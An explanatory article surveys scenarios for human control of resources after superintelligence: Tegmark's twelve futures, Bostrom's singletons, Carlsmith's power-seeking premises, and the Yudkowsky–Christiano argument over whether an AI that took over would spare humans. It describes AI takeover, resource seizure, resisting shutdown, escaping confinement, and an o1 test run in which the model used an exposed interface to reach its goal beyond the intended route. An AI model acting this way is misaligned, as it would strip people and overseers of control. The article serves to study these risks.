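# Human influence over resources after superintelligence: the scenarios and their conditions

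## What it means for humans to keep influence over resources

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Systems that good at planning, engineering and management might end up running most farms, mines, power stations, data centres and investment funds, either by seizing them or because people found it convenient to hand them over. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about what would then happen to humans. Much of the disagreement is about whether human choices would still change how the world's resources are used.

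The idea of superintelligence goes back several decades. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. A current definition, from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, is AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS News a more demanding example, a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people put together. The difference between the definition and Tegmark's example matters here because a system that beats every individual might still lose to humanity's combined institutions.

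Nobody has built a superintelligent system, and forecasts of when one might arrive differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it one to ten years away, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says current systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. When superintelligence arrives, if it does, is a separate question from what influence over resources humans would keep.

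Federal agencies in the United States now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", so an agency notice about "SI" may concern ordinary software. The change comes from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one.

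Resources are land, energy, raw materials, computing power, productive capital (such as factories, machines and patents) and, in the long run, matter and energy beyond Earth. People use resources to produce food, housing and medical care, but someone can receive plenty of these goods without having any say over the land or factories used to produce them.

### Surviving, living well, owning and deciding

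Phrases like "humanity flourishes" or "humans lose out" combine four separate questions: whether people survive, whether they live well, whether they own a share of the world's assets, and whether they decide how resources are used. Scenario writers often merge these, and some surveys of AI researchers cover extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question. Tegmark's list of twelve possible futures, however, includes some in which people are comfortable but powerless.

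Take a pensioner whose savings sit in a fund that an AI manager runs entirely. The AI picks the investments, votes the shares and sends her a monthly payment. She is alive, she lives well and she owns her units in the fund, but she decides nothing. Small changes to the story pull the other things apart as well:

- The government takes over all private funds and pays her the same pension out of an AI-run treasury. Her daily life is the same as before, and she owns nothing.
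- The manager reinvests every cent and the fund's rules forbid withdrawals. She gets richer on paper each year and cannot pay for heating.
- She has no savings at all, but sits on an elected board that can rewrite the manager's instructions or dismiss it. She decides without owning.
- The fund collapses and her neighbours feed her. She survives, and that is about all.
- She dies, and for fifty years the manager invests as her will prescribes. Her decision has outlived her.

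Of the four, only living well strictly requires another, because people must be alive to live well. The others can each be present or absent independently, so evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the rest. A forecast of enormous wealth, for example, is mostly about how well people will live.

The pensioner has what economists call a principal-agent problem. She (the principal) relies on a manager (the agent) who knows more than she does and may want something different. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay in Persuasion, calls superintelligence the "ultimate" case of this problem. The comparison is a good one even for readers who reject the ban. Auditors, regulators and rival managers protect the pensioner today because some of them understand the business about as well as her manager does. No human would understand a superintelligent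 manager's business that well, so she would have to rely on other AI systems to check it, and someone would have to check those systems too.

### Formal and effective control

The pensioner probably has a legal right to dismiss her manager. Such a right is formal control, which means holding the title or the vote. Effective control means being able to change what happens. Her right gives her little effective control if she cannot tell good management from bad, if every rival fund runs on the same AI model, or if leaving would cost her half her savings.

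A whole society can also keep formal authority while losing effective influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes one way this might happen. People and institutions delegate important decisions to automated systems because those systems appear more capable, efficient or reliable. Each delegation may be reasonable, but together they may weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. Writers on "gradual disempowerment" and their critics disagree about how likely this is.

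People can keep influence over resources without supervising everything. For Sienicki and Sienicki, it is enough that people can use suitable institutions to shape the important objectives, contest decisions and change the arrangements that govern what AI systems do. For example, a pensioner who has never picked a share has influence over resources if she tells her fund manager to get out of coal and the fund then sells its coal mines.

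Human influence over resources is meaningful when human choices change how resources are used and humans could still revise the arrangement. But this test does not cover how people come to want what they choose. If an adviser were persuasive enough to settle what a pensioner wants, her choices would still take full effect, but they would hardly be hers. Her ability to revise the arrangement helps somewhat, but only if something other than the adviser can prompt her to think again.

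### Share, amount, and whose influence it is

Suppose humans own all of an economy that produces 100 units a year. AI systems then expand it a thousandfold, to 100,000 units, and the human share falls to 1 per cent. Humans now receive 1,000 units a year, ten times as much as before.

Welfare depends mainly on the amount of resources people have, but influence more often depends on their share of the total, because anyone who wants to outbid, outvote or outlobby others has to be large relative to them. One exception is the holder of a veto, who can block a decision with a tiny stake. Where the total is fixed, as with land on Earth, a smaller share is also a smaller amount, so growth does not compensate people whose share is falling.

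"Humanity keeps control" is also ambiguous about which humans. It could describe a world where billions of people vote or one where a single general commands an army of obedient machines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, warned in September 2026 that even technical success would produce superintelligences obedient to "a tiny handful of people" (CBS News). Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, treat concentration of power among people and loss of control to AI systems as separate harms. They trace the first to a feedback loop in which the companies with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and talent, use them to build the best products, and so gain more of the market. Their account of losing control to AI instead assumes that automating most of the economy becomes possible and desirable,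 and that people do not understand the systems well enough to be confident in them.

Disempowerment here means the loss of meaningful influence by humanity as a whole. A lasting human dictatorship therefore does not count as disempowerment, even if everyone else could do little about it. This definition is useful because restraining a ruler is a different task from restraining an AI system, and a safeguard against one may be useless against the other or even increase the danger from the other.

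### When a loss is permanent

Disempowerment is a candidate for the worst outcomes because it might be irreversible, unlike past losses of control from which humans recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. People may still survive and even prosper under these conditions. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation or a temporary loss of control is not enough to meet the definition.

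They describe the process as a sequence of four steps: important authority passes to AI systems, meaningful human agency erodes, realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. None of these steps requires a disaster. Each step needs its own argument, so evidence that people are delegating more (the first step) does not show that they could never take the authority back.

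The distinction is easier to see in their notation. They write H for the degree of effective human influence at a given time, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They write Q for the probability that humanity avoids permanent loss of influence, given that some specified hazardous process F is under way:

P(permanent loss | F) = 1 − Q

A society can have a low H and a high Q, or the reverse. To use invented numbers, a society that lets AI systems run nearly everything during an emergency, but can reliably end the arrangement, might have an H of 0.1 and a Q of 0.95. One that still runs its own affairs but is about to hand them over irreversibly might have an H of 0.8 and a Q of 0.2. The second society is in far more danger, even though its current position looks better.

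Sienicki and Sienicki do not measure either quantity. Their framework is conceptual and has no calibrated scale, and they leave open how influence is spread among people and which decisions remain contestable. Classification also depends heavily on what counts as "realistic". Reasonable people will disagree about a case in which humans could regain influence only after three centuries, or only with help from an AI system that has no reason to provide it. Writing about the collapse of civilizations, Sienicki and Sienicki note that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. The same applies to influence, so it is hard to establish that a loss is permanent, even after it has happened.

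Their scheme tracks survival, civilizational capacity and agency, but not ownership. Omitting ownership is defensible if property matters only as a means to something else. But many hopes for the human future depend on people owning things, so the analysis needs to consider ownership separately.

### Alignment, singletons and multipolar worlds

An AI system is aligned if its goals and conduct match the intentions of a particular party, which has to be named. That party may be the developer, the user or humanity at large, and Whittlestone and Clarke mean the system's operators. The pensioner's manager could be perfectly aligned with the company that sells it and steer her savings into that company's products. Alignment can also fail without anyone noticing. Whittlestone and Clarke imagine AI systems in law enforcement that raise people's *reported* sense of safety by driving down complaints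 and hiding failures. If such systems are already integral to society when somebody finds out, correcting them may be very difficult or impossible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one highest decision-maker that no rival can displace. That decision-maker might be an AI system, a dictator, a world democracy, or even a set of global norms with the means to enforce them. A singleton could bind itself to strict limits, but if it does not, nobody outside it can correct its mistakes.

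In a multipolar world, several AI systems, states or firms hold power and none dominates. Humans might then keep some influence by playing one power off against another. But competition can also reduce human influence, because a firm or state that insists on slow human decisions may lose to one that does not.

### Why laboratories and governments now discuss it

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Two months later the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing in public about whether humans should hand any authority to AI. Axios had reported a view, said to be common inside the AI company Anthropic, that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected that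 view on 25 November in a post that called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* printed the post in full.

Amodei distinguished AI governing the world, which he opposes, from AI carrying out specific tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. The distinction is sound for a single task but less clear when AIs do the same task across the economy. An AI that manages one pension fund is carrying out a task, but if AIs managed nearly all funds, they would decide where most of the economy's capital goes, though nobody voted to give them that power. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Amodei's public position has been consistent but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice.

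Slogans about human control do not settle that. Three questions get further, and they apply to any proposed future:

- Who decides? The answer should name a person, a group, an institution or an AI system. "Humanity" is too vague, since it covers both the voters and the general.
- By what lever? People might rely on property, votes, law, the obedience of AI systems or the goodwill of AI systems. Each lever depends on something, and it fails when that something does.
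- Can the decision be reversed? This means asking who could reverse it, at what cost and until when. The pensioner who can change managers this year, but not once every fund runs on the same model, has a right with an expiry date.

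## The main lists of possible futures and what they assume

Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his popular book *Life 3.0* (2017), partly to get readers to say which one they would want. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence or two for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Most of the descriptions are about how people and machines get along, so working out who controls resources in each one takes some interpretation. "Uploads" are human minds copied into computers, and "cyborgs" are people with machine parts.

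| Scenario | Who controls resources | What lever humans keep | The assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences, each with their own property | Property rights | Superintelligences go on respecting the property of much weaker owners |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI | None over society as a whole | The AI has a good idea of how people should live, and keeps it |
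| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads in common | Shared decisions; the guaranteed income alone decides nothing | Abundance makes property unnecessary, and nobody builds a superintelligence |
| Gatekeeper | Humans, except over anything that could produce a second superintelligence | Ordinary politics and property | The AI sticks to its one task |
| Protector god | Humans day to day, a hidden AI in the last resort | A feeling of control, and an unknown amount of the real thing | The AI wants people to be happy and judges well when to step in |
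| Enslaved god | Whoever confines the AI | Confinement | A weaker party can hold a stronger one indefinitely |
| Conquerors | AI | None | The AI has no use for people and can remove them before they respond |
| Descendants | AIs, once humans have gone | Perhaps some say in what their successors are like | People accept replacement by machines they are proud of |
| Zookeeper | One AI | None | The AI has some use for living humans and none for their wishes |
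| 1984 | A human surveillance state | The rulers command the state; other people have little | The state can find and stop forbidden research everywhere, for good |
| Reversion | Humans with very little technology | Local custom and politics | No group anywhere starts developing technology again |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | None | Humans kill themselves off by other means first |

Only eight of these futures clearly contain a superintelligence. In the 1984 scenario, a surveillance state bans the research. In reversion, people go back to living rather like the Amish, and in self-destruction, something like a nuclear war or an engineered disease wipes out humanity first. Conn mentions no superintelligence in the egalitarian utopia either, and doesn't explain why a society that can upload minds would fail to build one. The reason would be clear if the society had a gatekeeper, but then it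 would have an AI that nobody can overrule. We can learn little from these four scenarios about what humans would control after superintelligence, because they mostly describe how it might never be built.

In two of the remaining eight, humans rely on a safeguard that is supposed to work whatever the AI's goals are: property rights in the libertarian utopia, and confinement in the enslaved god scenario. In the other six, what happens to humans depends almost entirely on the AI's goals. The benevolent dictator and the zookeeper have about the same power over people but use it differently. The gatekeeper leaves people to run most of their own affairs because its goals are very limited.

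Tegmark's dictator eliminates poverty and disease and divides the Earth into sectors with different laws, and people can move between them. But it also bans weapons, evading surveillance and building a rival superintelligence everywhere, and nobody can repeal these bans or redraw the sectors. However well the residents live and however many choices they have, they lack meaningful influence because they cannot change the arrangement. The protector god is a harder case because it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they are in charge. They could not tell whether it overrules one human decision in a million or one in three.

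Of Tegmark's scenarios, the libertarian utopia depends most on ownership. Tegmark expects land to become very valuable compared with manufactured goods, so even people who want nothing to do with machines could sell or lease a small plot to them and live on the proceeds. This assumes that the machines pay, but they might instead take the land or persuade its owners to sign it away.

### One power or many

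In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted futures into singletons, where one power is left at the top, and multipolar outcomes, where several are. The outcome depends a good deal on "takeoff", the time between AI that matches humans and AI that far exceeds them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives Bostrom's three speeds as minutes to days (fast), months to years (moderate), and decades to centuries (slow). A project with a three-month lead may end up with no rivals if takeoff takes a weekend, but the same lead matters very little if takeoff takes thirty years.

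The number of powers does not determine how humans fare. A benevolent dictator, a zookeeper and the state in 1984 could all be singletons. But the number does affect what humans would have to rely on. Under a single decision-maker, they would depend on its goals or constitution, and among several, on their own bargaining position. Bostrom was fairly pessimistic about that bargaining position. Once machines do all work more cheaply, wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, and people would then depend on any capital they had or on somebody's generosity. He also thought that a multipolar world might later become a singleton, so it may not be a final outcome.

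*The Age of Em* (2016), a book by the economist Robin Hanson, is about a single multipolar world. Its inhabitants are "ems", emulations of particular human brains that run on computers. An em can work much faster than the person it came from, and anyone with the hardware can make another copy. Competition among copies pushes em wages down to roughly the cost of keeping an em running, and the economy doubles every month or so.

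Humans cannot compete for jobs in this economy, so Hanson expects them to live as a sort of retired class, far from the crowded em cities. People with shares, land or patents get rich quickly because their investments grow with the economy. People with no assets, insurance or charity could starve. He thinks ems would mostly leave human property alone, much as workers today do with pensioners' savings, because everyone relies on the same laws and financial institutions.

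This is one of the few detailed accounts of what would happen to human owners, but two features limit how far it applies to superintelligence in general. First, ems are copies of people, so they would bring along human habits about property and law that an AI with a different origin might lack. Second, Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two of calendar time, though it would feel much longer to the ems. Even if human investors did well in that period, it would be little evidence of how they would do over the next thousand years.

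### Whether the present order survives

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted what experts expect to happen, which is a different exercise from sorting end states. They found three broad positions:

- **Dominance.** The first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains such military and economic superiority that it can disarm everyone else cheaply, and it keeps control of the AI that made this possible.
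- **Extinction.** Humans lose control of superintelligence, and then die out or become permanently disempowered.
- **Replacement.** AI takes over some or nearly all human work, while states, markets and property carry on in recognisable form.

The three positions differ on whether AI will overturn the existing order and, if so, whether the people who build it will be able to control it. Believers in dominance and in extinction agree that AI will overturn the existing order, but disagree about control.

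The label "extinction" is easy to misread, because the doctrine also includes futures in which people survive under permanent subjugation. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend the name on the grounds that the doctrine's adherents predict extinction most often and that the other outcomes are about as bad and as irreversible. But grouping these outcomes together hides differences that matter to anyone interested in resources. The doctrine is largely an argument about resources. Its adherents argue that almost any goal takes energy and computing power, so an uncontrolled superintelligence would sooner or later divert what people need, for instance by covering the planet with data centres and power plants.

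In the paper, "replacement" means the replacement of workers. People stay in the economy "even if only as capital holders and consumers". A pensioner whose AI manager makes every decision for her is still both, so a forecast that property will survive doesn't imply that owning it will give anyone influence.

The three doctrines do not cover an AI that escapes human control and then treats people well, so they leave out the benevolent dictator and the protector god. They also have no obvious place for many superintelligences, each obeying somebody different. These gaps may simply reflect which experts the paper draws on. Its four authors work at Conjecture and ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and they end by calling for urgent international coordination. Still, they quote their experts at length and admit that many of them fit more than one category. Anthropic's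 Dario Amodei is cited under all three, for the idea that a temporary lead might become durable, for a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, and for an essay in which AI automates most jobs without upending geopolitics.

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, stays much closer to the present. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ mainly in whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. Two of them, "Plateau" and "Big AI", end around 2029 without reaching superintelligence.

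Plateau begins with developers running short of good training data and investors losing interest. The outcome then depends on one enormous training run at a fictional company, FrontierAI. If the run disappoints, AI becomes a cheap and widely available tool. If it succeeds, a competitor soon publishes a comparable model, hackers remove the safeguards, and small firms and town governments spend the next year under attack. Governments then ban the open publication of large models, but the ban doesn't affect copies already in circulation. In Big AI, people come to plan, write and shop through a few companies, and in one ending these companies are so entrenched that even governments cannot challenge them.

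Unlike Tegmark's list, which describes only the finished futures, these stories show who made each decision and which decisions nobody could undo. Publishing a model is a small example of an irreversible loss of control, and it can happen with a model far less capable than a superintelligence.

### What varies from list to list

The lists differ on surprisingly few things: how many controllers there are, whether they are human or AI, what the AI wants, how fast the change comes, and whether anyone still respects ownership. A RAND paper by Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury, which Sarma and colleagues mention, proposes a similar set for comparing AI futures, including centralisation of ownership and speed of takeoff. Tegmark's twelve fall like this:

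| Dimension | Where the twelve scenarios fall |
|---|---|
| Number of controllers | One: benevolent dictator, protector god, enslaved god, zookeeper, 1984. Many: libertarian utopia, egalitarian utopia, reversion. Many, with one AI holding a veto: gatekeeper. Unclear: conquerors, descendants. None: self-destruction |
| Human or AI | Human: egalitarian utopia (with cyborgs and uploads), enslaved god, 1984, reversion, most of gatekeeper. AI: benevolent dictator, conquerors, descendants, zookeeper and, in the last resort, protector god. Both: libertarian utopia. Neither: self-destruction |
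| What the AI wants | Good lives for people: benevolent dictator, protector god. No second superintelligence: gatekeeper. People out of the way: conquerors. A few people kept alive: zookeeper. A graceful exit for humans: descendants. Open: libertarian utopia, enslaved god. No superintelligence: the other four |
| Speed of change | Open in all twelve |
| Ownership | Respected: libertarian utopia. Abolished: egalitarian utopia. Gone along with the owners: conquerors, descendants, self-destruction. Open: the other seven |

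The last row is the biggest problem for anyone using this list to learn about resources. Conn's summaries specify what happens to living people's property only in the libertarian and egalitarian utopias, which are both described as peaceful but treat property in opposite ways. In the enslaved god scenario, for example, the AI produces unimaginable wealth "that can be used for good or bad", but the summary doesn't specify whether people who don't control the AI own any of it, which is probably what they would care about most.

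AI can improve quickly inside a laboratory while farms and power stations go on as before, so Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of AI progress and the speed of economic change separately. Bostrom defines takeoff by AI's capabilities. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff by its effect on the economy, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a doubling in four years would be far faster than any growth in history.

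Economic evidence on how quickly AI will be adopted is mixed. American factories took two to four decades to get clear productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The electricity figure seems the better guide to how soon AI could take over industries such as mining, because rebuilding a factory is much harder than signing up for a website. But it might also be a poor guide if sufficiently capable systems could manage their own deployment.

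The speed of progress inside laboratories affects who gets ahead and whether anybody can catch up. The speed of economic change affects how long everyone else has to notice that control over land, energy and capital is moving, and to object. Fast progress with slow deployment is bad for outsiders, because they would see an ordinary economy until somebody decided to change it.

A third camp expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory to put a decade or more between AI that can fully automate research and superintelligent AI. On that view, people would have years to settle ownership and law while they still understood most of what was going on, though they could also spend those years handing control to AI.

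### Combinations the lists leave out

In one scenario, humans legally own nearly everything but decide nothing. People hold every share in every AI-run company, the courts enforce their ownership, dividends arrive on time, and nobody has stolen anything. But AI managers choose the investments, draft the options that go to the board, write the reports that the owners read, and cast the owners' votes because all the owners are too busy to attend.

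None of the twelve scenarios describes this world. The libertarian utopia includes the ownership and the protector god scenario includes the illusion of control, but no scenario combines them. The replacement doctrine could accommodate this world without identifying it as a distinct case. The omission matters in practice because laws that protect property would work perfectly in such a world but do nothing to restore human influence.

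The lists also omit the reverse case, in which humans own very little of a vast economy but still govern it. This could happen if elected bodies were able to set binding limits on how AIs use the capital they hold. The egalitarian utopia comes close, but it doesn't include superintelligence.

Tegmark's enslaved god scenario has one AI and one set of captors, and the dominance doctrine has one winner. If forty governments and companies each had an obedient superintelligence instead, each would control its own system very well. Humanity as a whole might still have very little control over the result, because anyone who paused to consult the public would lose ground to competitors. Bostrom's multipolar category and the think tank's "decentralised" variable are both broad enough to include this case.

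Listing futures also encourages people to treat them as alternatives, when one might lead to another. An enslaved god could stay confined for ten years, then escape and become a conqueror or a benevolent dictator, depending on goals that nobody had needed to worry about while it was confined. An egalitarian utopia could build a gatekeeper to protect itself. For many of these futures, it is more useful to ask how long they would last than whether they would happen, but we can't work that out from a static description.

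### What a scenario can and cannot show

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible. He is right, but evidence of likelihood is not the only thing people want from scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts of advanced AI in the same spirit. They also suggest that stories and simulations may be especially useful for thinking about breaks from trend, which extrapolation handles badly. (Language models drafted most of their review and the researchers checked it, so it is best read as a competent digest of other people's arguments.)

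Supporters of step-by-step scenarios such as AI 2027, whose authors have since moved their median dates towards 2030, argue that detail is useful because critics have to name the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a scenario can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible.

Arithmetic supports the sceptics' doubts about the story itself. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, so adding a detail to a story can lower its probability but cannot raise it. If a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8 to the power of eight, or about 17 per cent.

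Detail tends to make a story feel more likely. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that they had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. A separate group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would follow. The second group gave the higher figure, even though its scenario required an invasion as well as a break in relations. The invasion made the break more believable by giving a reason for it.

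However, an outcome can be much more likely than any one scenario that leads to it. If humans could lose control of resources by six routes, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 5 per cent chance, then each scenario is unlikely to happen but the outcome has a 30 per cent chance. A gripping takeover scenario may therefore never happen, and finding a broken step in it rules out only that scenario, not takeover by other routes.

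The number of scenarios on a list that share an outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Three of Tegmark's twelve futures end with no humans, but this doesn't mean extinction has a one-in-four chance. The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly for being diverse and thought-provoking, which are good reasons to include a scenario in a policy exercise but have little to do with its probability.

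Near-term scenarios have the advantage that they can be checked against events, which is not currently possible for the zookeeper scenario. In Plateau, AI agents lose track of long tasks and progress flattens by late 2026. Evidence available at the start of that year already suggested otherwise. Sarma and colleagues report that four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days at the end of 2025, and that the evaluation group METR found one of these models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours.

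Stories about the future can also change it. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A story about a race for superintelligence could have the same effect. Amadori and colleagues worry that governments will race if they expect the winner to take everything, and that racing makes it more likely that everybody loses control. Assumptions about timing can also influence decisions. In war games held in 2024, players recommended very different policies depending on how they defined human-level AI and how much warning they thought they had.

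It is more careful to read each of the twelve futures as a conditional. If superintelligences respect the property of owners who could not defend it, then people with land can live well in the libertarian utopia. If a weaker party can confine a stronger one for as long as it likes, then the captors of the enslaved god decide what happens to its output. It is fairly easy to believe that these outcomes would follow from their conditions, but the conditions themselves need evidence, which a well-told story does not provide.

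## What humans might keep after an AI takeover

An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control against the wishes of humans, could end with the AIs getting rid of people, as in Tegmark's conquerors scenario, but it need not. People who take the possibility of a takeover seriously disagree about what the AIs would leave for humans. They agree more about why an AI might attempt one, since more resources would help it pursue almost any ambitious goal.

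### The case that AIs would seek resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, unless its designers took special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources and would resist attempts to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued more generally that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that systems with very different goals would still pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

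The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the worry into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones above it hold:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build highly capable AIs that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| AIs that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than AIs that would, but look attractive anyway | 40% |
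| Some AIs do seek power in such ways, and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

Anyone who shares Melanie Mitchell's doubts about current systems will think superintelligence is less feasible, but that mostly postpones the question of what happens if somebody builds it.

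The best objection about incentives is that nobody has to build an ambitious AI, since a company could sell easygoing ones that use only a few gigawatts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also points to a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a management interface that somebody had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret text it had been assigned to retrieve. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence on an assigned task, but weaker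 evidence that it produces ambitions beyond the task, such as wanting the Sun.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments matter most for the claim that power-seeking is hard to avoid. But even when resources are useful for a goal, seizing them isn't necessarily the best way to pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found a bias towards preserving its desires and keeping options open, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. Some goals can also be satisfied with few resources. Yudkowsky's answer is that an AI would probably have a jumble of wants, and if even one of them has no upper limit, a little more energy always helps. That seems right about an AI with such a jumble, but developers don't choose goals at random, and Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate still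 allows a good chance that training works.

Comparative advantage shows that two parties who both stay around can gain from trade, but not that AIs would let humans stay around. Yudkowsky gives a worked example of these gains before rejecting the argument that an AI wanting more resources would trade for them instead of taking them. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either amount. If each makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes all the buns and swaps half of them for 15 hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45, even though Freedonia is better at making both. But Sylvania gains only if it continues to exist and keeps its land. When horses lost their jobs to cars, nobody was obliged to go on paying for their hay. Humans would need some other reason to expect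 AIs to let them stay, such as a shared interest in property law.

Carlsmith also doubted that local damage would grow until everyone was disempowered. He thought weaker AIs might try first and fail, which would at least be a warning, and that several AIs might keep each other in check. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague Nate Soares, counters that several AIs could just as well divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. The rival systems in AI 2027 reach such a settlement.

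Carlsmith was nearly certain that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. People living through it might care more about whether the AIs that took over left them anything.

### The price of sunlight

Some enthusiasts for faster AI development argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligences would not need Earth. In an essay replying to them, Yudkowsky imagines an AI building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, and asks how much energy the AI would lose by leaving a hole so that light still reached Earth.

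The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance *d*, its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², and Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². Earth's share of the light is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

With Earth's radius *R* = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and its distance from the Sun *d* = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky puts the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault at $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault wouldn't notice losing $77, but that alone would not lead him to give it to a stranger. Similarly, the small size of Earth's share would not by itself lead a superintelligence to leave that sunlight to humans.

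The figure is a good estimate of the light an AI would give up, but it leaves out the value of the Sun's mass. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and an AI would need mass to build computers. If it took the Sun apart, a hole in the shell would not help, and Earth would need another source of light.

Keeping people alive, on the other hand, could be much cheaper than keeping the planet as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing the food would take far more, since crops waste most of the light that falls on them.)

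Paul Christiano, in a comment on Soares's essay, thinks that sparing humans would set an AI back mainly through delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat as a by-product, and he guesses that keeping Earth liveable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. The AI would lose some resources during that delay because the expansion of the universe keeps moving distant galaxies out of reach. Christiano estimates that the AI's total gain from killing humans would be between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources.

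### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano's main argument is that if sparing humans would take a billionth of all resources, an AI that cared about them even a billionth as much as about everything else might spare them. Even a very small preference for or against sparing humans would outweigh the resources at stake, so he thinks the discussion should be about whether an AI would have such a preference.

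Christiano thinks an AI that took over would quite possibly devote a trillionth of its resources to humans. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and humanity readily spends more than that on the environment, on strangers and on honouring gods that most of the spenders doubt exist. He expects AIs' preferences to form messily, as human preferences do, and he knows of no model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that AIs will be completely indifferent to humans.

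Soares gives several reasons why an AI that did *not* care about people would kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy, and people would freeze once it enclosed or dismantled the Sun. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build another, and killing them could be easier than watching them forever. Christiano finds this last reason weak for a very powerful AI, which could police humans with trivial effort.

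Yudkowsky's example of Arnault's $77 is also an argument about indifference. He allows that Arnault could spend the money on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and says the outcome depends almost entirely on that condition. Christiano could accept all of this. An AI would give up little by leaving humans some resources. That gives it no motive to do so, but it means a very weak motive would be enough. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how likely a weak motive is.

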